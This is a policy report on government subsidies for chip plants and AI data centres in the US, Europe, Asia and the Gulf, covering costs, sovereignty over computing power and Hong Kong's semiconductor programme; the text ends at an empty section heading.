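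The administration gave up its main way to make Intel build factories, but it gained some influence over the company's future. Intel is the only American company that can make leading-edge processors. If Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business, the government can buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale.

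In July 2026 the government signed preliminary agreements worth up to $874 million with seven other companies, also in return for a minority stake in each, TrendForce reports.

The research programme has fared worse. GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled $7.8 billion of awards, most of it for a national research centre. The department said the centre's operator had been set up illegally. GAO estimated that at least two years of planning were lost because of the change.

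### TSMC's plants in Arizona

TSMC's site near Phoenix is the clearest success so far. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the first plant was increasing its output of 4-nanometre chips and contributing to profits. TSMC planned to start installing equipment in the second plant in the last quarter of 2026 and in the third in September 2027. Apple alone is getting 100 million chips a year from Arizona, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). Intel also began large-scale production at a new Arizona plant in late 2025.

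TSMC has repeatedly increased its planned investment. It announced a $12 billion plant in May 2020 and had raised the total to $65 billion by April 2024, according to Global Construction Review. The total rose to $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (Stimson, 2026) reports that TSMC added another $100 billion on 4 December 2026, for a potential total of $365 billion. Much of this spending is planned for the 2030s, and TSMC can slow it if demand weakens.

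TSMC's federal award includes about $6.6 billion in direct funding and $5 billion in loans. The direct funding was about 10 per cent of the company's planned investment in 2024 and is now less than 2 per cent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress in June 2025 that 4 per cent or less seemed appropriate. Samsung's $4.7 billion award was almost 13 per cent of the $37 billion it planned to spend in Texas.

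The administration has also used the threat of tariffs. In August 2025 Trump said he would impose a 100 per cent tariff on chips but spare companies that were building in the United States. The January 2026 tariff was much narrower. Under a trade agreement reached with Taiwan the same month, a Taiwanese company building an American chip plant can import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity free of chip tariffs. The limit falls to 1.5 times once the plant is complete. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that runs the subsidy programme, credited this agreement for TSMC's July expansion.

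### Europe's 20 per cent target

The EU Chips Act took effect in September 2023. It aimed to mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment and to raise Europe's share of world chip production from about 10 per cent to 20 per cent by 2030. Since the world market was also growing quickly, Europe would have had to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach 20 per cent.

The European Court of Auditors, the EU's spending watchdog, concluded in April 2025 that Europe was very unlikely to reach the target. It cited the European Commission's forecast of 11.7 per cent in 2030. The auditors noted that the Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion of the funding, while the world's leading manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion to invest over three years. National governments have to provide most of the subsidies, and the Commission must approve each large subsidy to ensure that it does not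 unfairly distort competition within the EU.

Relying on a few large projects was also risky. Germany offered Intel €9.9 billion towards two plants in Magdeburg that would have cost €30 billion. Intel postponed them in 2024 and cancelled them in July 2025. The region's most advanced production is at a plant in Ireland that Intel began building before the Chips Act existed.

The largest surviving project is in Dresden, where TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP are spending about €10 billion on a plant for chips of 12 to 28 nanometres. Germany is paying half, and TSMC aims to start production by the end of 2027. In a McKinsey Global Institute model of a 28-nanometre plant in Germany, a subsidy on this scale cuts the cost of a finished wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the cost in Taiwan. The Dresden plant will make no AI chips and will mainly supply car and industrial companies, which suffered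 badly in the chip shortage of 2020 to 2023.

In September 2025, all 27 member states called for a second Chips Act, with faster approvals and better coordination between EU and national funding. The Commission held a consultation on a second act that autumn. The auditors had urged the Commission to do a "reality check" on its targets before writing another strategy.

### Japan, South Korea and India

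Japan paid about 40 per cent of the cost of TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, which opened in 2024 and makes chips of 12 to 28 nanometres. TSMC originally planned a 6-nanometre plant next door, but has switched to a leading-edge process. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the first plant made this easier because TSMC already had relationships with Japanese suppliers and partners, and local universities and authorities had set up training programmes.

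Rapidus, founded in 2022, is the riskier bet. Its backers include Toyota, Sony and SoftBank. Japanese companies had fallen far behind in advanced processors, so Rapidus is trying to skip several generations with a 2-nanometre process licensed from IBM. It made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. The government plans to raise its support to about ¥2.9 trillion, more than twice what it has promised TSMC. Even if the plant works, Rapidus will need customers willing to leave TSMC for a newcomer.

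South Korea aims to keep its lead. Samsung and SK Hynix already make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The government has preferred tax credits and loans to grants. In 2025 it raised the tax credit for large chipmakers' investment from 15 to 20 per cent and enlarged its support package to 33 trillion won, much of it in cheap loans.

India started with almost no commercial chip production. Under a $10 billion programme launched in 2021, the central government pays half the cost of an approved plant, and state governments often add more. Public money covered about 70 per cent of Micron's $2.75 billion packaging plant in Gujarat. The Indian company Tata is working with Taiwan's Powerchip on an $11 billion plant for chips of 28 nanometres and larger. These chips are too old for AI, but India hopes to train a workforce by making them, much as Taiwan did.

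| Place | Main public support | Results |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion for plants; 35% tax credit | TSMC makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona; Intel has a leading-edge plant there |
| European Union | Target of €43 billion, public and private | Dresden plant due by the end of 2027; Intel's Magdeburg plants cancelled |
| Japan | About ¥1.2 trillion for TSMC; ¥2.9 trillion planned for Rapidus | TSMC makes 12- to 28-nanometre chips; Rapidus has made 2-nanometre prototypes |
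| South Korea | 20% tax credit for large companies; 33 trillion won package | Samsung and SK Hynix lead in memory, as they did before |
| India | $10 billion, plus money from states | Micron's memory-packaging plant; Tata's chip plant planned |
| Taiwan | Tax credits of 25% for research and 5% for equipment | Most of the world's advanced chips |

The sums are not directly comparable, because a loan costs a government much less than a grant of the same size and a tax credit has no fixed budget.

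### Why Taiwan keeps its newest processes

Taiwan's government welcomes some of TSMC's expansion abroad. In March 2025 President Lai Ching-te called the Arizona investment the "best model" for building supply chains that did not rely on Chinese producers, Fortune (2025) reported. But officials apply a rule they call N-2, which lets a company make chips abroad only with processes at least two generations behind its newest in Taiwan. When Lutnick pressed Taiwan to move 40 per cent of its chip supply chain to the United States, Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun said in February 2026 that this was impossible.

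The security argument for the limit is the "silicon shield", the idea that as long as other countries depend on Taiwanese factories, they have a strong reason to protect the island, and China has a reason not to risk destroying the factories. Nobody knows how much weight either government gives this. Every plant that TSMC opens in Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to a crisis in Taiwan but, if the shield works, also slightly weakens one of Taiwan's protections against one.

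TSMC prefers to build the first factories for a new process near its research staff in Taiwan, because its engineers have to fix thousands of small problems before the process produces enough working chips. Once the process is stable, the company considers moving it abroad, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. TSMC's second Arizona plant should begin making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, about two years after the company started volume production at 2 nanometres in Taiwan.

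This delay matters less for AI chips than for phones. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a 4-nanometre process that already runs in Arizona, and its newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre one. The number of chips Arizona can make is a bigger limit. TSMC said in 2025 that the site, as then planned, would eventually hold about 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. Most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

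### What it would take to match Taiwan's costs

TSMC has filed plans for a plant in Brazos County, Texas, that would make chips at 2 nanometres or better from 2031. Tools and equipment account for $14 billion of the $22.6 billion cost (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

The tools would cost the same in Taiwan, because the same few suppliers sell them everywhere. Construction would be much cheaper. The McKinsey Global Institute finds that it costs at least twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, and TSMC has put the ratio as high as five. If construction costs twice as much, the same plant in Taiwan would cost

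$14 billion + ($8.6 billion ÷ 2) = $18.3 billion,

which is $4.3 billion less than in Texas. If it costs five times as much, the gap is $6.9 billion.

Running costs are harder to work out. In McKinsey's model of a 28-nanometre plant in Taiwan, equipment accounts for about 35 per cent of the average cost of production over the plant's lifetime. At that share, $14 billion of tools for the new plant would imply a lifetime cost of about $40 billion. This is probably too high, since leading-edge plants tend to spend a larger share on tools, but it gives a sense of scale. The industry association's 2020 estimate of a 30 per cent gap would then come to $12 billion. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10 per cent more in Arizona than in Taiwan, which would put the gap at less than $4 billion.

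| Estimate of the American disadvantage | Subsidy needed to match Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Construction costs twice as much | $4.3 billion |
| Construction costs five times as much | $6.9 billion |
| Lifetime cost up to 10% higher | Up to $4 billion |
| Lifetime cost 30% higher | $12 billion |

The 35 per cent tax credit would be worth $7.9 billion if the whole $22.6 billion qualified, enough to close every gap in the table except the last, and $4.9 billion if only the tools qualified. To claim it, TSMC would have to begin construction by the end of December 2026, unless Congress extends the deadline.

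If foreign incentives explained 40 to 70 per cent of the 30 per cent gap in 2020, the underlying disadvantage was only 9 to 18 per cent, which is closer to the 10 per cent estimate. Labour may explain part of the remaining difference. American wages are roughly three times Taiwan's, but labour makes up less than 2 per cent of wafer costs in TechInsights' model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. In McKinsey's model of an older process, labour accounts for about half the difference between the two countries. The United States may therefore be at less of a disadvantage in leading-edge chips, where spending on tools outweighs everything else, than in the simpler chips that cars use.

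Wccftech reports that plant and equipment cost four times as much per wafer at TSMC's American sites as in Taiwan, partly because the American sites make fewer wafers. TSMC expects its overseas plants to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. It can easily afford that, because its gross margin is around 60 per cent.

### Which plants would companies have built anyway?

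TSMC announced its first Arizona plant two years before the CHIPS Act passed. Subsidies may still have influenced that decision, because federal officials were already negotiating with chipmakers and TSMC could reasonably expect some help. The later expansions are harder to attribute to grants, since TSMC has planned $300 billion of additional investment since 2024 with no announced increase in its award.

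Fortune (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributed the July 2026 expansion to "strong multiyear demand from our leading U.S. customers". The Trump administration credits its trade policy. Both have reasons to prefer their own explanation. TSMC's is consistent with its decision to move production at its second plant forward from 2028 to 2027, for which it cited demand for AI. But demand alone would not explain why it built in Arizona when construction is so much cheaper in Taiwan, so tariffs, the tax credit and customers' fear of a war probably all had some influence.

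The boom has strengthened the case against renewing the tax credit. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a subsidy for data centres and urges Congress to let it expire. When Congress passed the law, its budget office expected the tax provisions to cost about $24 billion in total, and the Texas plant alone could claim a third of that.

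The American and German governments offered Intel billions for plants in Ohio and Magdeburg, but Intel did not have enough customers to fill them. Subsidies probably make the most difference to projects that have customers but would cost too much without help, such as TSMC's plants in Dresden and Kumamoto. TSMC would have had little reason to build plants for older chips in such expensive places if the German and Japanese governments had not paid so much of the cost.

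In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen compared American counties that had chip plants with similar counties that did not. They estimated that the law created 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry, and found that the hiring began in 2021, when the Senate took up an earlier version of the bill.

The Harvard economist Chodorow-Reich (2025), in *Comments and Discussion*, doubts that the law caused all of this. The comparison counties had almost no chip workers, so they are weak evidence of how the industry would have grown without the law. There was also a global chip shortage at the time, and his figures, adjusted for changes in how companies were classified, show that German chipmakers increased their hiring in much the same way.

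*Where the CHIPS Fall*, a 2026 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston working paper by Wu and Liu, compares employment in the county around Phoenix with a statistical estimate based on other counties whose employment had followed a similar path before TSMC broke ground in 2021. By 2025 the county had about 26,500 more jobs than estimated, mainly in construction, wholesale trade and technical services. Wu and Liu found no measurable change in chip manufacturing jobs, because Intel was cutting staff while TSMC was hiring. Federal grants came to about $550,000 per job, or nearly $1 million with tax credits, compared with $22,000 to $125,000 in earlier studies of government stimulus spending.

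The cost per job should fall as more plants open, since the study covers less than a quarter of the investment companies had announced. Jobs are also a poor measure of a programme that is mainly about security. A better measure is how many advanced chips the United States could still make if Taiwan's factories stopped.

### What a domestic plant still imports

Judged that way, the American programme has a serious gap in packaging. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC's Arizona plant was sending wafers to Taiwan, where workers cut, tested and packaged the chips. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore have stopped deliveries of chips made in Phoenix. TSMC plans to build packaging plants in Arizona. The American company Amkor is building one nearby but has postponed production from 2027 to 2028. GAO found that the Commerce Department had cancelled or paused awards under its research programme for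 advanced packaging.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory. The United States has promised up to $958 million in grants and loans to SK Hynix, which plans to package this memory in Indiana but makes the memory chips themselves mainly in South Korea. Micron, an American company, is expanding at home, although it has delayed the first plant at its New York site from 2028 to 2030.

The lithography machines will keep coming from ASML in the Netherlands. The Commerce Department has given $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for such machines. Even if that works, ASML's machines would still need thousands of other specialised parts. Many of the chemicals and gases a chip plant uses also come from abroad.

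Some of these imports are riskier than others. The Netherlands and South Korea are American allies, and a war over Taiwan would not necessarily stop ASML from shipping machines. A plant can also keep using its existing machines for years if it can get spare parts and maintenance. Packaging is the most urgent problem because so much of it is done in Taiwan. It is also much easier to move than chipmaking.

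### If every government subsidises at once

When one country raises its subsidies, others have to follow or risk losing investment. By the industry association's own figures, up to 70 per cent of the American cost disadvantage in 2020 came from other governments' incentives. The United States now offers a 35 per cent credit, South Korea has raised its credit to 20 per cent, and Europe is considering a second Chips Act. Governments could end up paying chipmakers much more for about the same distribution of plants.

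Making everything at home would be far more expensive. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group estimated that fully self-sufficient supply chains in every region would need at least $1 trillion of extra upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65 per cent. No government outside China is attempting anything like that. A few large plants outside Taiwan would provide some protection for much less money, especially if allies shared their output.

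The risk of a glut depends on the kind of chip. Subsidised factories in China have already pushed the price of older chips there 25 to 30 per cent below prices elsewhere, according to the McKinsey Global Institute. A new 28-nanometre plant in Europe or India also has to compete with Taiwanese plants that paid off much of their equipment years ago. The new plant could need state support long after it opens.

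Leading-edge chips and memory are scarce, so extra plants are unlikely to stand idle soon. But governments are competing for the same lithography machines and experienced engineers, and while these are in short supply, some of the subsidies will raise equipment prices and wages instead of adding capacity. Demand may also be quite different by the time the plants now under construction open, between 2027 and the early 2030s.

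## States that buy or host computing power instead of making chips

Few governments could pay for a chip plant like the one TSMC plans in Texas, and fewer have the engineers to run it. Many instead import AI chips, or invite foreign companies to bring their own, and put them in data centres at home. A data centre can open within a year or two and mainly needs electricity, land and money.

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) tracks more than 170 national projects to build AI infrastructure or models. Over three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so American companies take part in about half of all the projects. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that commitments to build such computing capacity would exceed $100 billion in 2026.

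Countries without their own data centres have to rent computing power abroad, often on poor terms. Some Kenyan start-ups work at night because overseas capacity is cheaper then, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Governments also dislike keeping health records or military work on computers that another state's officials could access.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who made them

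Sovereign compute is computing power that a state can count on. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, show that a country can have it in one sense and lack it in another. They examine how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and chip suppliers.

A state can inspect a data center on its own territory and regulate the company that runs it. But the owner's home government can also give that company orders, wherever the data center is, and the chip supplier's government can stop deliveries of new chips.

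Hawkins and colleagues examined nine cloud companies that together have about 70 per cent of the world market. These companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of linked data centres, and 132 of them offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The 132 regions were in 33 countries, and only 24 of them had chips suited to training models. The United States had 26 of the regions, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any regions offering AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

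Far fewer countries have AI regions that belong to their own companies. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Only 26 regions were in the United States, so American companies ran at least 61 in other countries. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* notes that only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, and that American companies supplied over 95 per cent of the chips.

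These figures count regions, not chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. They also leave out small local cloud companies and data centres that do not sell to the public, including most of those that governments are now announcing.

### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious single project. When President Trump visited in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The full campus would have more than twice the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The project is led by the Emirati AI company G42, whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser.

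The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari, 2026). The UAE also agreed to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That is nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents for each company, or less than half a per cent of the world's AI compute at the time. A rack of 72 such chips draws roughly 135 kilowatts, so the whole allowance needs

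(35,000 ÷ 72) × 135 kW ≈ 66 megawatts,

which is little more than 1 per cent of the planned campus. American companies are to use most of the rest. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement gave them four-fifths of the chips.

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urges Washington to publish the security requirements so that other Gulf buyers know what they would have to do.

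The campus needs a lot of power and is an obvious military target. At full capacity it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces, damaging two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that their services were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named the Stargate site as a target and showed it on a map.

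Cornwell and colleagues' sources say the UAE now intends to spread the project over a network of sites, some possibly underground and protected by air defences. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

Builders have finished the first two buildings of the UAE-US AI campus, and engineers are preparing them for use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings will provide 200 megawatts, or 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity. Saudi Arabia is at an earlier stage. The Saudi company Humain wants about 6 gigawatts of capacity by 2034 and planned to open its first two sites, of up to 100 megawatts each, in 2026.

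### Malaysia and Singapore as hosts

Malaysia and Singapore mainly host computers for foreign companies. Singapore has more than 1.4 gigawatts of data centres but is short of land and power. It stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and has since planned to add at least 300 megawatts. Much of the demand moved across the strait to the Malaysian state of Johor.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country's 117 approved projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. That exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's record peak demand of about 20,000 megawatts, set in 2024, so most of the projects' demand must still be planned. In mid-2025 the national utility was supplying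 data centres with only about 600 megawatts.

Chinese tenants were an important part of the expected demand, and the American rule of November 2026 put both their business and the supply of new chips at risk. The day after the rule's release, shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company that builds electrical infrastructure for data centres, fell as much as 19 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

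A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He said some operators had reserved large amounts of electricity and set half of it aside for Chinese clients. The damage will be uneven, since many Malaysian data centres run ordinary cloud services for social media and online shops.

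Two days after the release of the US rule, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow it. He also asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they applied to data-centre services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Before the rule, he had said that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

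On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies. Singapore was already investigating Megaspeed alongside the American authorities.

Malaysia could not easily refuse. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit of approved projects, compared with 38 billion from China. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved.

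### Europe and India: public money for domestic users

The European Union wants its own companies and researchers to have enough compute to train leading models. The European Commission plans to make €20 billion available for up to five data centres it calls "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If all five used Nvidia's Blackwell generation, their combined computing power would equal that of around 1.2 million H100 chips, about a quarter of the computing power Google held at the end of 2025.

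The planned EU sites still have to be built. EU governments did not change the law to allow the funding until January 2026. For now, researchers and start-ups use public supercomputers such as JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

The EU is also trying to control who runs the computers. Its Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of European ownership and location, with stricter standards for more sensitive work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*. American companies have responded with products designed for sovereignty. Amazon, for example, is spending almost €8 billion on a "sovereign cloud" in Germany that EU citizens will run. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that such products give governments more control over infrastructure and data, but often change the form of their dependence on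 foreign companies without ending it.

India subsidises the use of chips instead of building a few large sites. Private data-centre companies bid to supply computing power under the government's IndiaAI Mission, and start-ups, universities and public bodies apply to use it. The government pays up to 40 per cent of the cost, and users pay about 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) an hour for a chip. The scheme has more than 38,000 chips, and in February 2026 the government said it would add 20,000.

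India's scheme spreads a small supply of chips widely. Even if every chip were as fast as an H100, their total computing power would be about 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is enough to train a modest model in Indian languages or support hundreds of research projects, but not to compete with the largest developers. Private companies own the chips, and the Indian government has bought time on them, so it has no stock of its own.

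| Place | Planned | Built or running |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus | 200 MW built, not yet in service |
| Saudi Arabia (Humain) | About 6 GW by 2034 | First two sites, up to 100 MW each, due in 2026 |
| Malaysia | 23.5 GW maximum demand, all data centres | About 0.6 GW in use in mid-2025 |
| Singapore | At least 0.3 GW more, all data centres | Over 1.4 GW |
| European Union | Up to five gigafactories, about 500,000 chips | No gigafactories; public supercomputers |
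| India (public scheme) | About 58,000 chips | Over 38,000 chips |

### What the United States offers and asks for

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete AI packages, including chips, cloud services, models and security, for particular countries. The government can back selected packages with loans, guarantees or insurance. A country that accepts a package gets working AI infrastructure sooner. The United States benefits because the country becomes a customer for American technology and has less need for China's. The packages must still comply with export controls.

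Pax Silica, a grouping that the State Department launched in December 2025, covers the whole supply chain from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined early in 2026. Members promise to co-operate on investment and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not binding, and signing it does not guarantee access to chips. Singapore, a founding member, still fell under the licence requirement of November 2026.

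Bilateral deals go further and include more specific demands, as the UAE's promises on China and Stargate show. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* describes three American positions on sovereign AI that may be incompatible, so it is hard for a host country to know how long the terms of its deal will last.

### If Washington withdraws access

Suppose a Gulf state hosts a 1-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia chips owned by an American company. Local ministries and businesses have a contract for a fifth of its capacity. After a quarrel, the American government orders the company to stop serving them.

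The company could obey within hours, because it can close user accounts from the United States. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* describes a partial precedent, in which an American order aimed at one class of AI model users also affected allied institutions, reportedly including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models.

The host could sue or fine the company. It could also cut off the electricity, which would hurt the American users of the other four-fifths but would not restore service to its own ministries. Most drastically, it could seize the site. Its engineers would then have to get control of thousands of machines without the owner's passwords or encryption keys, and erase and reinstall much of the software. They could probably get many of the chips working, since CUDA and many AI models can be downloaded.

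A host that could not buy spare parts would find it harder to keep its chips working. Meta recorded 148 interruptions from faulty processors and 72 from faulty memory in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. At that rate, a year's faults would equal about 9 per cent of the number of chips. Some faults need only a restart, but for others the host would have to take parts from other machines. It would also fall behind quickly. If the world's 8-bit compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, a cluster with 1 per cent of the total would have about 0.15 per cent after two years.

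Supporters of hosting can reply that Washington would hesitate to give the order. The Middle East Institute argues that to outscale China, the United States must expand its computing capacity through overseas partners, mainly in the Gulf. If so, the United States also needs the host's electricity and money. Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the researchers behind the three-level definition, has compared the influence that countries with computing power might gain to that of oil producers.

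Hosting data centres may give a state less lasting leverage over foreign companies than hosting oil wells did. In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon described an "obsolescing bargain" between foreign companies and the countries that host them. A company can demand good terms before it invests, but it cannot move a mine or an oil well once it has paid for one, so the host can then raise taxes or nationalise the site. Several oil states did so in the 1970s. A data centre's buildings and power lines are just as hard to move, but its chips lose most of their value within a few years, so the host keeps needing new shipments.

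The host's leverage therefore depends on how much of the tenant's computing capacity it holds and how easily the tenant could replace it. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal about a tenth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, so losing them would be a nuisance. A full 5 gigawatts would be much harder to replace while power and chips are scarce in the United States, though the new plan to spread the sites around the UAE could delay the buildout to that size. A host can also carry out a threat to shut down a tenant only once, because it will then find it hard to attract another.

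Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country identifies what it depends on at each stage and spreads its purchases among several suppliers and partners. For a host, this could mean requiring a local company to run part of the cluster and hold its encryption keys, keeping spare parts in the country, and using open models that no foreign company can switch off.

A second chip supplier would help these states most, but China is the only realistic alternative to the United States, and buying Chinese chips can put the American supply at risk. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day.

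## Hong Kong's semiconductor programme

Hong Kong's government is paying to bring back chipmaking, which the city has almost entirely lost, and has granted land for a very large data centre. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, but the city has its own customs border, currency and stock exchange. This combination makes it hard for other governments to deal with in their chip policies.

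### How the first chip industry came and went

Fairchild Semiconductor, a pioneer of the integrated circuit, opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in the early 1960s. It made the silicon in the United States and shipped it to Hong Kong, where workers attached fine wires, sealed the chips in casings and tested them. The workers earned about 25 cents an hour, roughly a tenth of American wages. Motorola and Ampex followed. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, these companies became known as the "Shaolin" academies of the local electronics industry, after the monastery famous for its martial arts training.

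Assembly was easy to move because it depended more on cheap labour than on costly machines. When mainland China opened to foreign investment at the end of the 1970s, it offered cheaper land and workers just across the border, and the factories gradually left. Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore also faced rising wages, but their governments helped companies move into more advanced chipmaking. Hong Kong's colonial government followed a policy it called "positive non-interventionism" and mostly let industries grow or decline on their own.

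The Standard suggests that Hong Kong might otherwise have produced its own Nvidia or TSMC, but concedes that the city's rise as a financial centre would then have gone differently. Hong Kong is still richer per head than Taiwan or South Korea, so the old policy is hard to call a failure. The stronger criticism is that it left the city dependent on finance, property and trade.

### Why officials want to intervene

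Gao Teng runs the Microelectronics Research and Development Institute (MRDI), the public body at the centre of the programme. In September 2026 he argued that Hong Kong cannot compete in chips if it relies on the free market, because governments everywhere are spending heavily on them (Hong Kong China News Agency, *香港第三代半導體芯片研發與試產中試線年底運作*, 2026). The city has almost no existing industry to attract engineers and investment, and Gao said a private company would have almost no chance of surviving alone against giant competitors.

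He also argued that Hong Kong suits the industry better than people think. Equipment is the largest cost, and the city charges no import tariffs on it. Land is expensive, but a chip plant produces so much per square metre that the rent hardly matters, and a modern plant needs few workers on the factory floor. But Singapore does not charge tariffs on chip equipment either, and an automated plant still needs experienced engineers, who are scarce in Hong Kong.

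Gao's argument explains why a chip plant in Hong Kong would need public money, but not why Hong Kong should want one. Ministers justify building one mainly by pointing to national strategy. Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation, technology and industry, presents the programme as part of China's 15th Five-Year Plan and its drive for advanced manufacturing. Paul Chan, the financial secretary, told Li (2026), in *HK to set up first national manufacturing innovation center*, that Hong Kong was in the best position to attract top researchers from all over the world.

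In September 2026 the city published its first five-year plan. It has 105 indicators, according to Xinhua's *Hong Kong unveils maiden 5-year plan, charts roadmap for high-quality development* (2026). One is spending on innovation, which the plan aims to raise from 1.63 per cent of GDP in 2024 to 3 per cent after 2030. Based on Hong Kong's 2024 GDP, companies and government together would have to spend more than HK$40 billion (about US$5 billion) extra a year.

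Other officials have been more careful than Gao about the free market. The government insisted that the five-year plan was a framework, not a planned economy, according to *Hong Kong unveils first 5-year plan to broaden the city's identity* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. In RTHK's *HKSTP chair sees five-year plan as key opportunity* (2026), Cordelia Chung, who chairs the public corporation that runs the city's science parks, supported the plan so long as it respected free-market rules.

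### The institute and its pilot lines

The city's legislature approved HK$2.84 billion (US$364 million) in May 2024 to set up and run MRDI, which is installing two pilot lines in the Microelectronics Centre in Yuen Long, a district near the mainland border. MRDI is not trying to build a commercial factory, and its funding would pay for only a small part of a leading-edge chip plant.

A pilot line fills a gap between the laboratory and the factory. A university team may make a few good transistors by hand without knowing whether the process will work repeatedly on whole wafers, and commercial plants are reluctant to interrupt production to test it. MRDI would run the team's design through production equipment, measure how many devices work, adjust the process and perhaps make a small first batch for customers. It expects to do about 50 such runs a year once both lines are fully operating.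 In TVB News' *HK eyes to leverage its edge in developing technological self-reliance* (2026), Gao describes the institute as a neutral, shared platform.

Accounts differ on when the lines will start. In April 2026 the lawmaker Duncan Chiu cited reports that they would not operate until 2027. Sun replied that they would start by the end of 2026, according to the Hong Kong government's *Promoting synergistic development of innovation and technology industries*. In October, when MRDI was still installing and commissioning the equipment, Gao gave the same date in Semiconductor Today's *MRDI to lead operation of Hong Kong’s first national manufacturing innovation center*. But the institute does not expect to have all 80 of its fabrication staff until the first quarter of 2027, so the lines will probably do little before then even if they start on time.

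### The national centre, the tool factory and the land

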